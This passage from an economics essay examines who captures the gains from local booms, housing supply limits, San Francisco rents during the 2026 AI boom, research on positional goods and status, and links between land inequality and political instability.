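| Renters' purchasing power | +6.7% | +3.7% | +7.6% |
| The same in the other city | +3.3% | +1.9% | +0.7% |

Landlords do best where it is hard to add homes and people are eager to move in. If builders could add no homes, rents would absorb the whole gain. If nobody were willing to move in, workers would keep all of it, even in a city with no spare land, because no newcomers would bid against them for homes.

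For each 1 percent of extra productivity growth in a city, the number of college graduates there rose by 5.82 percent and the number of workers with no more than a high school education rose by 3.23 percent. The less educated workers moved less, and during the 1980s their pay rose nearly twice as much, by 1.12 percent against 0.60 percent for graduates. Local booms therefore narrowed the pay gap between the two groups. Less educated workers were in a position somewhat like that of landowners, because their numbers grew slowly when demand rose.

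### What a boom does to other cities

A worker who leaves Dallas for a better job in Houston makes labor slightly scarcer in Dallas and frees up a home there. To estimate such effects, Hornbeck and Moretti divided the workers that each boom attracted among cities of origin in proportion to migration in the late 1970s. They then calculated how these departures affected wages and rents, using published estimates of how housing costs respond in each city and an assumption about how wages respond.

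Houston's modest productivity gain drew in about 86,000 workers by 2000, of whom 4,551 came from Dallas. In the average other city, it raised earnings by only $9 per worker over the whole twenty years and lowered rent by $8. But there were 192 other cities, and each of them was also receiving small effects from all the rest. Added up for the average renter, in 2017 dollars, the changes between 1980 and 2000 were:

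| | From growth in the renter's own city | From growth in other cities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +3,823 | +931 | +4,754 |
| Cost of housing | +1,286 | −1,059 | +227 |
| Cost of other local things | +900 | −741 | +159 |
| Purchasing power | +1,636 | +2,731 | +4,367 |

Higher housing costs offset a third of the average renter's raise within a booming city, but about 5 percent nationally, because rents fell in the places that people left. For the average worker, including homeowners, 38 percent of the gain in purchasing power came from booms in other cities. Hornbeck concludes in Chicago Booth's *Who Benefits Most from Productivity Growth?* that homeowners across the United States "are not capturing a substantial portion of the gains".

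That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the method calculates the effect on other cities' housing only from the number of people who move. If households everywhere become richer and want larger homes or better streets, rents rise in every city. Comparing cities can't detect this shared rise, and the estimates based on moving don't include it. Hornbeck and Moretti's total shows that local booms mostly shift land value from one place to another, but not how a nationwide rise in income affects land values.

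### Riches without new jobs

In a factory boom, workers receive the money as wages. Automation would probably send more of it to asset owners, and two other kinds of local boom resemble that pattern more closely.

A local boom can happen when a company first sells its shares to the public. Its staff may have been rich on paper for years, but only then can they easily sell shares to pay the deposit on a house. In *Cash to Spend*, Barney Hartman-Glaser, Mark Thibodeau and Jiro Yoshida found that house prices near the headquarters of Californian companies rose after the companies listed on the stock market. Companies tend to list when their industry is doing well, so some of that rise might have happened anyway. But a listing creates few jobs by itself, so it is a better guide than a new factory to what happens when shareholders get richer and the workforce stays the same.

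Oil and gas booms in the United States often pay landowners directly, because many own the minerals under their land and lease the drilling rights for a share of the sales. James Feyrer, Erin Mansur and Bruce Sacerdote, in *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks*, followed the spread of fracking between 2005 and 2012. Each million dollars of new production brought the county about $80,000 in wages and $132,000 in royalties and business income. Most of the money therefore went outside the county, to drilling companies, their suppliers and their investors.

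Landowners also did not get a much larger share where the rock was richer. Jason Brown, Timothy Fitzgerald and Jeremy Weber, in *Capturing Rents from Natural Resource Abundance*, found that where the average well yielded twice as much, the royalty rate was only one or two percentage points higher. If a well sells 10 million dollars of gas and the royalty rate is 15 percent, the owner gets 1.5 million. If the well is twice as good and the rate is 16.5 percent, the owner gets 3.3 million, while the rest, from which the driller must pay its costs, grows from 8.5 to 16.7 million. By Ricardo's reasoning, full competition among drillers would have given landowners nearly all the advantage of the better site. Landowners also receive a payment on signing, which may make up some of the difference. But many signed before anyone knew what the ground was worth, and often only one or two companies could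 drill there. The owner of a scarce site gets the full rent only if several buyers want it and the owner knows its value.

The same conditions apply to land for data centers, where electricity connections are often scarce. Suppose a data center would earn 50 million a year after costs, and the grid operator needs four years to connect an ordinary field. A similar field with a working connection is then worth up to 200 million more, ignoring interest. A builder who can run gas turbines on the ordinary field for an extra 20 million a year would pay at most 80 million more for the connected one. Because this premium comes from a queue, it would shrink as the grid expanded, unlike the premium for a city-center corner, which could last indefinitely.

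### San Francisco in 2026

The AI boom has brought high pay to a few thousand people and created a great deal of share wealth, and much of this money has gone to San Francisco, a small, built-up city. Sharon Song's *San Francisco rent prices hit new records* reported in July 2026 that the city's median one-bedroom rent had passed $4,000 a month for the first time and that no American city had faster rent growth. By October, according to Caijing's *AI热潮推高美国旧金山房租 房东“逐客令”飙涨44%* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, the average one-bedroom rented for $4,400 a month, over 25 percent more than a year earlier and almost three times the national average.

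These are rents for homes on the market, and most tenants were not paying them. About two-thirds of San Franciscans rent, and the city controls the rent of more than 160,000 homes. Sitting tenants in controlled flats shared in the gains from the boom by keeping part of the land rent that landlords could otherwise collect. A tenant who pays $2,500 a month for a flat that would now rent for $4,400 saves $22,800 a year, which the landlord could collect if she left. Eviction notices rose 44 percent in a year, and Caijing describes landlords using loopholes to get old tenants out.

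In September San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a "rent emergency" (Gilman 2026, *Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom*). He proposed more legal aid for tenants facing eviction and a limit on rent increases in recently vacated homes, which would reduce what landlords gain by pushing tenants out.

House prices also climbed. McAlinden (2026), in *How the AI boom is turbocharging San Francisco's housing market*, described rising median prices and fewer homes for sale across the Bay Area. ABC7 San Francisco's *'A million dollars over asking'* (2026) describes a house listed at $6.5 million that sold for more than $8 million. Such sales are at the very top of the market. The estate agent Chris Chour (2026), in *San Francisco Bay Area Real Estate in 2026*, puts the city's median sale price over the year to November at $1.7 million and the average at $2.24 million,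 which is higher because a few expensive houses pull it up.

Rents and house prices may not move together from here. A tenant pays rent out of this month's salary, while a buyer may pay with shares and base an offer on expectations for the next ten years. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. If the decline lasts, it should lower house prices before rents, unless AI companies start cutting staff. Chour's figures can't show whether this has happened, because a drop in the final month barely changes a twelve-month median.

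San Francisco's boom is a single, recent case, so it can't be used to measure what AI caused. Rents there fell sharply in 2020, when office workers stopped coming in, so part of the later growth was a recovery. In *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101*, Alvarado (2026) reports that many residents blame the rents and evictions on a lack of homes, while others think that explanation is too simple. Economists are having the same argument about American cities in general.

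### Do building limits explain expensive cities?

Homes cost more in San Francisco than in Houston, and the usual explanation is that Houston builds more of them. Economists measure how readily a city builds by its housing supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of homes grows when their price rises 1 percent. A boom that raises prices by 10 percent brings 20 percent more homes if the elasticity is 2, but only 5 percent more if it is 0.5.

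Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, tested this explanation on American cities between 2000 and 2020. They split the cities at the median of each of four well-known measures of how hard it is to build, including an index of local planning rules. Where a city's total income grew one percentage point a year faster, its house prices grew 0.5 to 0.6 points a year faster. Prices and the number of homes responded equally in cities where building was supposedly easy and cities where it was supposedly hard, as if supply elasticity were about one in both groups. When they used the exact scores instead of the two groups, they estimated that San Francisco's prices would have been about 4 percent lower if it had Houston's elasticity.

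House prices rose faster in cities rated harder to build in. By one measure, they grew more than 2 percent a year above inflation in the most constrained cities and less than 0.5 percent in the least constrained, or roughly 50 percent against 10 over the twenty years. But the constrained cities did not add homes more slowly. Louie and colleagues suspect that people simply wanted to live in them more. Coastal California, for example, has very good weather as well as steep hills and strict planning rules.

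Critics including Salim Furth object that a city's total income depends on how much it builds, since a city without new homes can't take in new workers. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) answered in *Response to Furth (2025)* that this does not undermine their test, because the ratio of housing growth to price growth should still measure a city's willingness to build, however many people come. If 1,000 newcomers raise prices by 2 percent and the number of homes by 1 percent, and 5,000 newcomers raise them by 10 and 5 percent, the supply elasticity is 0.5 either way. For the test to miss real differences between cities, those with tight housing supply would have needed unusual improvements in construction just when their incomes grew fast. That seems unlikely, and the results held when Louie and colleagues used changes in demand that were unrelated to local building.

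In their *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), Louie and colleagues say they still think supply matters and that a new technique for building cheaply would lower prices. Their test shows that the usual measures fail to separate cities that build readily from cities that don't, either because the cities hardly differ or because the measures are poor. In Hornbeck and Moretti's data, rents rose by 2.3 percent per point of productivity in cities with tighter housing supply and 1.2 percent in cities with looser supply. This hints at a difference, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

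Lutz and Sand (2026), in *Highly Disaggregated Land Unavailability*, attribute the problem to how land unavailability is measured. The most widely used measure is the share of land within a circle around a city that is too steep or too wet to build on. It is 39 percent for Chicago and 38 percent for Las Vegas, although mountains surround Las Vegas while Chicago can spread freely to the west and south. Lutz and Sand mapped slopes, water and wetlands in 30 different ways for each city and used machine learning to find which patterns went with rising prices or with new homes. They scored each city with a model trained on other cities, so that the scores would not simply reflect the city's own history.

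Their index explains differences in price growth, and steep slopes matter most. They disagree with Louie and colleagues less than it first appears, because more usable land led to more homes but held down prices only in the least constrained cities, and mostly in the 2000s. The index doesn't cover planning rules, so it can't show what relaxing them would do.

Both studies compare cities with each other, so they would miss a change that affected all of them. Baum-Snow and Duranton (2025), in *Housing Supply and Housing Affordability*, find signs that limits on building have tightened in the United States since 1980, and Lutz and Sand also find that building nationwide has become less responsive to prices. *The Effect of Land Supply for New Homes on Residential Investment*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, explores a cause unrelated to planning law, a shortage of large empty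 plots where firms can build many houses efficiently.

### Auckland changes its rules

Auckland's 2016 planning reform gives a more direct test. It allowed denser building on about three-quarters of the residential land in New Zealand's largest city. In *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland*, Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared areas where the rules changed with areas where they didn't and found a strong rise in construction. Some builders had presumably moved projects to the areas with looser rules from the other areas, but the result held even after allowing for an implausibly large number of such moves.

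In *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?*, Greenaway-McGrevy then compared Auckland's rents with those in a weighted mix of other New Zealand towns where rents had moved like Auckland's before the reform. Six years after the reform, three-bedroom homes in Auckland rented for 26 to 33 percent less than in the mix. The size of the gap depends on rents in those towns, which rose fast during the period. If some Aucklanders moved to them and pushed up rents there, the comparison overstates the reform's effect. One city is also a small sample, but Auckland provides evidence that comparisons between American cities can't, because its zoning law changed while its terrain stayed the same.

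Land rent can rise even as homes get cheaper. Suppose a house rents for 30,000 a year and the building costs 15,000 a year in financing and upkeep, which leaves 15,000 as land rent. If new rules allow three smaller homes on the plot, each renting for 22,000 and costing 12,000, the land rent doubles to 30,000, even though each tenant pays less. Owners of plots that were already full lose, because they face more competition and can't add homes.

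### Remote work

Remote work lets people live farther from their jobs, so it should reduce what landlords near offices can charge. Arpit Gupta and colleagues found in *Flattening the Curve* that during the pandemic, rents and home prices fell in the centers of most large American cities and rose farther out. Cheaper travel has the same effect in a model city with a fixed population where everyone commutes to the center.

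Total demand for housing did not fall, because people who work at home want a spare room. Louie and colleagues used the share of people who already worked from home before 2020 to predict which cities would see the most remote work. Between 2019 and 2023, house prices rose more in those cities, and building permits rose two to three times as much as prices did. Once again, the pattern was similar in cities where building was thought to be hard. Remote work has therefore moved land rent around within cities and possibly raised the total. San Francisco's record rents in 2026, among people who could do much of their work from anywhere, suggest that they had always been paying for more than a short commute.

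### When everyone gets richer at once

A city can boom because outsiders move to it, but a whole country has far fewer outsiders to draw on. This removes one source of pressure on rents, which accounts for most of the pressure in Hornbeck and Moretti's figures. The rest comes from existing residents with more to spend. Louie, Mondragon and colleagues (2026) separate the two sources in *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets*. In their model, every household needs one home, and homes differ in quality, which includes size, finish and location. When poor migrants arrive, builders put up cheap homes and prices hardly change. If all the residents win a lottery instead, nobody needs an extra home, but prices rise because they all bid for better ones.

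A nationwide boom from automation would look more like the lottery. Households in the model spend a constant share of what they have left after paying for a basic home on quality. How far its price rises then depends on the elasticity of its supply. Suppose that leftover income doubles:

| Elasticity of supply of quality | Price of quality | Amount of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100% | 0% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% |
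| 3 | +19% | +68% |

Cheap automated construction could move the supply of bigger rooms and better kitchens towards the bottom row or beyond. A short walk to the opera stays in the top row, where everyone spends twice as much without living any closer.

Louie and colleagues show that if only the rich win the lottery, more of them may move to an attractive city and outbid poorer residents, raising prices while the population falls. They suggest this could describe California since the pandemic. In that case, a poorer tenant loses her home in the city even though her wage has not changed and building housing is no harder than before.

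## Experiments and surveys on status

If automation made a whole country richer at once, the price of homes in its best locations would depend partly on how much people care about living better than others, rather than living well. Economists have studied this by asking people to choose between imaginary societies, following people whose neighbors get richer, and holding auctions in which only some people may bid.

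### Choosing a society for a grandchild

A pay raise can please someone because it lets her buy more and because it moves her up compared with other people. The degree of positionality is the share of the value of an extra dollar that comes from moving up. It ranges from 0, when she doesn't care what others earn, to 1, when a raise is worth nothing to her if everyone else gets it too.

Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, measured it with a formula that simplifies to

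satisfaction = own income / (average income)^p

where p is the degree of positionality. If everyone's income rises tenfold and p is 0.45, each person is as pleased as if she alone had received a 3.5-fold raise. The average has also risen tenfold, and 10 divided by 10^0.45 is 3.5.

They asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica in which of two societies an imaginary grandchild would be more content. Asking about a grandchild was meant to help the students set aside their own circumstances. In society A the grandchild earns 300,000 colones a month, then about $1,000, and the average is 360,000. In society B the average is 240,000, and in one of the questions the grandchild earns 245,000. Moving from B to A raises the grandchild's income by 22 percent and the average by 50 percent. In the formula these changes cancel out if p is 0.5, so a student who picks B has a p above 0.5. Across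 seven questions the grandchild's income in B fell from 300,000 to 200,000, and the answers narrowed down each student's p.

The average p was 0.45, but few students had a value near that. For 44 percent it was below 0.125, and 31 percent chose B every time. They did so even when the grandchild earned 200,000 there, which was a third less than in A but the same relative to the average. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some students followed a simple rule to get through a hard exercise, or liked to think of themselves as people who do or don't care about status.

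Sara Solnick and David Hemenway had asked a simpler question in *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey of 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About 48 percent chose the smaller income. Under the formula, anyone whose p is above one third should choose it, because the second option doubles their own income but raises the average eightfold, and 8^(1/3) is 2. Between 42 and 52 percent of the Costa Rican students were above one third, so the two surveys agree well on income.

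### Houses, cars and vacations

For particular goods, Alpizar and colleagues told students that the grandchild's employer provided the good, so that the family could not choose how much to spend. One question offered a house worth 36 million colones where the average was 43.2 million, or one worth 29.4 million where the average was 28 million. The average degrees of positionality were:

| | All consistent answers | Without students who always chose A or always chose B |
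|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Cars | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Vacation | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Houses and cars come out as more positional than insurance and vacations, as Hirsch would have expected, but even for a house, more than a third of the value does not depend on what the neighbors have. The high figure for vacations is doubtful. Solnick and Hemenway offered a choice between one week off when others had none and two weeks off when others had four, and only 20 percent chose the single week. At the same threshold, about half of the Costa Rican students made the positional choice. The Costa Rican survey also made every good equally visible. In real life, people see a neighbor's car but not his insurance policy, so Alpizar and colleagues think that insurance and vacations may be less positional than their figures suggest.

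Solnick and Hemenway found that people cared most about their relative standing in physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, more than for anything on sale. In their 2005 survey, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, health and safety were among the least positional items.

People may prefer a relatively good house for reasons other than envy. Legal Planet's *The Environment as a Non-Positional Good* (2010) cites research in which people preferred a $300,000 house where the median was $200,000 to a $400,000 house where the median was $600,000. The post suggests that they simply want the better schools that come with a relatively expensive house, in which case even a parent who doesn't care what the neighbors think would make the same choice.

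### Does the positional part grow with wealth?

These surveys do not support Hirsch's argument that positional goods matter more as people get richer, though they test it poorly. Costa Rican students with richer parents cared less about relative income, and Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of income in 2005. Alpizar and colleagues note that rich people may compare themselves with other rich people, in which case a question about the national average would miss much of their concern for status.

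The appendix to their paper shows that the degree of positionality for income is an average of the degrees for all goods, weighted by how people spend an extra dollar. If a family splits the dollar evenly between housing and insurance, its figure is about 0.49. If it becomes rich enough to put the whole dollar into housing, the figure rises to 0.56. Moving money between ordinary goods therefore changes the figure little.

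A bigger change would require the goods themselves to become more positional. A family with six bedrooms may want a seventh only to have more than the family next door. The formula rules this out because it keeps p constant at every income, and a survey that asks students one set of questions can't detect it. To detect it, economists would have to ask the same families the same questions as they grew richer, or compare countries carefully. Studies in poor countries have given more mixed results on whether people are hurt by others' incomes, which may mean that the concern grows with wealth or only that the studies differ.

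### Rich neighbors and better-paid colleagues

People's answers about an imaginary grandchild may not match how they feel about their real neighbors. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, compared reported happiness with average earnings nearby. According to the World Database of Happiness' summary, *Luttmer (2005)*, the data covered 8,944 Americans living as couples between 1987 and 1994, who rated their lives from 1 to 7. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbors earned more. Luttmer followed the same people over time and found that the pattern did not come from unhappy people moving to rich areas. He found suggestive evidence that comparison with neighbors caused the pattern.

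*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) notes that rich neighbors can affect a person through public goods, the cost of living and expectations about the person's own future income, as well as through direct feelings such as envy. Using Gallup survey data, it links higher incomes within a person's own ZIP code to greater well-being and higher incomes across the metropolitan area to lower well-being. Envy alone would more likely produce the reverse, since people see their closest neighbors most. Rents fit the pattern better, because a tenant shares a housing market with the whole metropolitan area, while a rich ZIP code may also have good parks and schools. Some of the apparent harm from status comparison in these data could therefore be an effect of land rents.

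A lottery gives a cleaner comparison because chance decides who receives the money. The Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postal code every week, with 19 households on average, and gives cash and a new BMW to those who bought tickets. About a third of households in a typical winning code win, and Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues put the average prize at about eight months' income. Most winners of a BMW sold it. *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (2008) reports that neighbors' winnings affected what people spent on cars and on the outside of their homes, both of which others can see. A later version, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors* (2010), reports that households without tickets had significantly higher car consumption if they lived next door to a winner.

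Six months after the lottery draw, the winners' neighbors were no less happy, but the winners were no happier either. This is weak evidence that neighbors don't mind, because a survey question that can't detect the effect of eight months' extra income on the winners could easily miss some envy among their neighbors. The car purchases are more informative, although a household that sees a neighbor's new car may simply learn that it is a good car.

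In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed the pay of state employees. Those who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their jobs and more likely to look for another, while those above the median became no more satisfied. This suggests that people dislike earning less than their peers more than they enjoy earning more. But the lower-paid employees also learned what their employer was willing to pay, which would be a sensible reason to look for another job even if they felt no envy.

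*The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) reports that professional athletes paid below the average performed worse as the gap grew. But teams pay less to players they expect to decline, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from pay.

Housing is the case closest to land rent. Alpizar and colleagues quote Karl Marx's remark that when a palace rises beside a small house, "the little house shrinks to a hut". Clément Bellet tested a similar idea in *The Paradox of the Joneses* (2017), using American housing surveys from 1984 to 2009 and records of about three million suburban houses. When builders put up larger houses in a suburb, existing owners became less satisfied with their own homes and more likely to move up to a bigger one and take on new loans. American suburban houses had grown much larger since 1980, but satisfaction with them had stayed level. Envy may not explain all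 of this, because large new houses can also bring traffic and block views.

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that such races cause not only hurt feelings but also large, tangible harm that people can hardly avoid. Where a school admits children by address, a family that does not compete for a better address sends its children to a worse school.

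### Wanting what others can't have

None of these studies isolates the pleasure of having something that other people want and can't get. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, proposed that someone's value for a good is

own liking + a × (the most by which any excluded person's liking exceeds it)

where a measures how strongly she enjoys others going without. Suppose she would pay 4 for a shirt for its own sake, a is 0.5, and an excluded person would pay 10. The shirt is now worth 4 + 0.5 × 6, or 7, to her. If everyone who is excluded likes the shirt less than she does, the second term is zero and it is worth 4.

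They first offered a custom T-shirt for sale to 118 people in a university laboratory, using a method that gave buyers no reason to understate what they would pay. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die in front of everyone to choose who would not be allowed to buy. The median bid among the rest was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy, and the average bid was nearly 50 percent higher.

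The experimenters next ran auctions for a single shirt, with 274 people. Economists normally expect fewer bidders to lower the price. In rooms of four, barring one person at random raised the seller's expected revenue from $1.70 to $4.04. When the experimenters barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, revenue stayed close to its level with everyone bidding. This fits the formula, because people who don't want the shirt much can't supply the extra pleasure.

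Being picked in public might also make the remaining buyers feel lucky, or make the shirt look scarce. So Imas and Madarász ran an experiment online, where nobody could see anyone else, and asked each buyer for bids on an art print under several rules. Of 446 buyers, some learned that the other people in their group wanted the print at least as much as they did. These buyers bid $3.67 on average when one other person risked exclusion and 68 cents more when three did. About half raised their bids, 29 percent did not change them and 20 percent lowered them. Buyers who learned that the others wanted the print less did not raise their bids. In a final study of 100 people, the median bid rose from $4 to $6 if 40 of them would be excluded at random. Imas writes in his essay that this "nearly doubles" the median, but the increase is 50 percent.

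The bidders were spending small sums that the experimenters had given them on objects they hadn't come to buy, so the percentages would probably not carry over to a house or a car. The results still matter for who gains from cheap goods, because a company whose machines could make a million identical jackets for almost nothing might earn more by making a thousand. Imas and Madarász report that limited editions of some sneakers sell at 800 to 1,000 percent above similar versions. That premium is economic rent, and it goes to the brand's owner, who may be neither a landowner nor a worker.

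### Prints by people and prints by machines

Workers get some of this rent only if exclusivity is worth more when a person made the thing. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this by taking bids on physical art prints described as having different amounts of AI involvement. Being one of a kind rather than one of many copies added 44 percent to the value of human-made work and 21 percent to the value of AI-generated work. Imas attributes the difference to people assuming that a machine can always make another, whatever the seller promises.

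Imas's essay gives the percentages but not the number of bidders or the starting prices, and the dollar value of exclusivity depends on the starting prices. If a common print sold for $10 when a person made it and $6 when a machine did, exclusivity would add $4.40 to the human-made print and $1.26 to the machine-made one. If both started at $10, it would add $4.40 and $2.10. The result also shows that exclusivity raises the price of machine-made work, so a brand owner could still profit from rationing it.

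There is much more research on how people judge art once they know who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same paintings less, and rated them as less beautiful and less profound, when they were labeled as machine-made. Other researchers have found similar effects for music and news headlines. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes three studies by Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement in which listeners enjoyed and even preferred AI-generated songs until they learned that AI had made them.

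People can rate a work lower without spending less on it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a person or by AI. Readers rated the story lower under the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to give up as much money and do as much work to finish it. *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich et al., 2026) uses bids from a general online sample for artworks and for mugs printed with poems. Such bids are better evidence about future wages than ratings are, although a buyer who pays extra for a human poem may value a connection to the poet and not care about owning something others lack.

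### The contest for college places

In education, a positional contest can use up resources without creating more of what people want. Elite American colleges have added few places, so if every applicant's family spends more on preparation, the admitted students may be better taught, but about as many are admitted as before.

American parents seem to have joined such a contest in the 1990s. *The Rug Rat Race* (2010), by Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey, showed that the time parents spent on child care fell for three decades, then rose sharply from the mid-1990s, about twice as much among college-educated parents as among others. The rise was surprising because the pay those parents gave up by working less had also risen. The Rameys' explanation is that the number of college-bound students surged while places at good colleges did not, so parents competed harder. They found no similar rise among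 educated parents in Canada, where university rankings matter less. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it is hard to explain the difference by parents everywhere enjoying their children more.

South Korean families compete for educational rank mostly by spending money. Statistics Korea estimated that they spent 29.2 trillion won (about $21 billion) on private tutoring in 2024, 7.7 percent more than the year before, although the number of pupils had fallen. Four in five pupils received tutoring. Families earning at least 8 million won a month spent 676,000 won per child each month, compared with 205,000 won in families earning less than 3 million. Tutoring also teaches useful things and provides childcare while parents work, so only part of this spending is positional. But rising spending on fewer pupils looks more like competition for rank than growing demand for learning.

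Cheap AI tutors could save families money while taking more of their children's time. In the earlier example, two advertisers each spent the same total when advertisements became cheaper and bought more of them. Suppose families competing for college places behave the same way, a tutor charges 40,000 won an hour, and the family values an hour of the child's free time at 10,000 won. A family that spends 500,000 won a month, including the value of the child's time, gets 10 hours of tutoring. With a free AI tutor, the same total covers 50 hours. The family saves 400,000 won a month, but the child loses another 40 hours and the college admits the same number of students. Real families would probably stop before 50 hours, since free time becomes more valuable as less of it is left.

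Families may also put the money they save back into the contest. Where a good school takes children from its own neighborhood, families can spend the money on housing there, so it goes to landowners instead of tutors.

### Can people invent more rankings?

Land is scarcer than status in one respect, because people can create new rankings. Among 100 people judged only by income, ten are in the top tenth. If they also care about nine other rankings, such as chess, running, cooking and local politics, and all ten rankings are unrelated, about 65 of them are in the top tenth of at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Real rankings overlap, since money and free time help with most hobbies, so the true figure would be lower.

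Imas and Madarász's experiments also suggest that a new ranking relieves the scarcity of status only if outsiders come to care about it. Their bidders paid more for the print only when the people who might go without it wanted it at least as much. By the same reasoning, leading a club that nobody else wants to join confers little status. People who ignore the old ranking still gain, because they stop bidding for its top places.

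According to the University of Vermont, Solnick's later research suggests that Americans want to be just ahead of their neighbors. The households on a street can't all be ahead of one another, and each one that gets ahead gives the one next door a reason to spend a little more.

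## Scarcity, ownership and political stability

Competition over scarce things might also destabilize a country, and researchers have studied four ways this could happen. Landless farmers may rebel. Homeowners in places where prices have stagnated may vote for anti-establishment parties. Rulers who live on rents may neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need, and ambitious people who can't get a top post may turn against those who have one. The evidence comes from rice-growing villages, Danish suburbs, oil monarchies and past revolutions, not from an economy where machines do most of the work.

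### Unequal land and revolt

Russett's *Inequality and Instability* (1964) found that countries with more unequally divided farmland tended to have less stable politics. A later researcher, who measured instability by deaths from political violence, found a weaker link. The correlation with land inequality was 0.29 for 1961–65 and 0.20 for 1948–67. Squared, these correlations mean that land inequality can account for about 8 percent and 4 percent of the variation between countries.

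Land may also matter mainly because it affects incomes. Muller and Seligson (1987), in *Inequality and Insurgency*, tested this with the most comprehensive international figures then available on land inequality, landlessness and income inequality. Income inequality explained political violence better than land distribution did, even after they controlled for government repression, the strength of separatist movements and economic development. Muller, Seligson and colleagues (1989), in *Land Inequality and Political Violence*, then disputed a rival measure of land inequality that the political scientist Manus Midlarsky had tested in Latin America and the Middle East.

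The usual measures of land inequality leave out people who own no land. Suppose 20 of a village's 100 families own five hectares each and the other 80 own nothing. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to almost 1 when one family has everything, is 0 among the owners and 0.8 among all the families. According to *Rural Grievances, Landholding Inequality, and Civil Conflict*, studies that compare countries had failed to link unequal land with civil war, but a measure that counts the landless does predict conflict. Concentrated ownership gives tenants a grievance, but it may also give landlords the means to suppress them.

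The second effect may explain an odd result from South Vietnam. Mitchell's statistical study *Inequality and Insurgency* (1967) found that the government had the firmest control in provinces where land was unequally distributed, few peasants farmed their own plots and nobody had redistributed the land. Landlords there may have kept their tenants obedient. The war may also have shaped land ownership, because landlords could collect rent only where the government's soldiers protected them.

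In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels found that countries where land was unequally distributed were less likely to become democratic, while those with unequal incomes were more likely to. They argue that rising incomes at the top often go to new groups, such as factory owners and merchants, who want a share of power because they fear the old rulers will seize their wealth. If they are right, democracy often came about because rich people wanted to protect their property, and it need not bring redistribution. Owners of AI companies might similarly want courts and parliaments that protect what they own but have little interest in sharing it.

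### Giving land to tenants

Michael Albertus found in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) that dictators have redistributed more land than democracies have. A ruler needs a reason to break with the landowners, and a democracy gives landowners more ways to block redistribution through parliament and the courts. Albertus and Victor Menaldo also found that Latin American dictators who seized property on a large scale between 1950 and 2002 tended to stay in power longer.

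Taiwan's land reform is the best-known success, and the Nationalists who carried it out governed until 2000. They had fled there from mainland China in 1949, owed little to Taiwanese landlords, and had just lost a war to Communists who promised peasants land. Their government first limited rents to 37.5 percent of the main crop. In 1953 it bought most rented land above about three hectares per landlord and sold it to the tenants for two and a half times the annual harvest, paid over ten years at 4 percent interest. A tenant who had paid 37.5 percent of each harvest in rent now paid about 31 percent, and after ten years he owned the land.

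South Korea carried out a similar reform around 1950, and inflation during the Korean War wiped out much of the landlords' compensation. The countryside stayed quiet afterwards, but student protests overthrew the president in 1960 and the army seized power in 1961. Land reform may have removed the danger of a peasant revolt without making the government secure. Both countries also had American aid, large armies and fast growth, so it is hard to say how much the reforms contributed to stability.

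South Vietnam began a comparable reform in 1970, giving tenants title to the land they worked. *The Political Consequences of Land Reform in Southeast Asia* points out that President Thieu's regime collapsed within a few years, though mainly for other reasons. North Vietnam's army conquered the country in 1975. The same work uses the Philippines to argue that land reform started by a conservative dictator in a very unequal country tends to add to instability in the long run. Ferdinand Marcos's reform covered only rice and corn land, and he lost power in 1986. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had suggested that a reform can either replace a revolt or help start one by raising hopes it doesn't meet.

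Peru provides a cleaner test because its land reform affected neighboring districts differently. The military government expropriated large estates between 1969 and 1980, organizing the reform by zones that often cut across older administrative boundaries. Albertus compared districts in the core of a zone, where the government took a lot of land, with similar districts just outside it. The core districts had less violence in the later war between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement.

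This evidence applies only partly to an economy of cheap machines. A plot of rice land gave a family work, food and independence from the landlord. A city apartment gives shelter, and a share in a data center gives income, but neither gives its owner a living from her own work. Rural landlords could also threaten tenants with the loss of their livelihood, which most city landlords cannot do. Muller and Seligson's result is more useful here, because incomes can be very unequal whether they come from land or from machines.

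### House prices and populist votes

In rich countries, political arguments about land are now mostly about housing. *Sheltering Populists?*, by Ansell, Hjorth and colleagues, studies the Danish People's Party, a right-wing populist party, by which they mean one that claims to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite. They used results from about 1,400 voting precincts in ten elections between 1998 and 2015, and the average housing price per square meter in each precinct's postal area.

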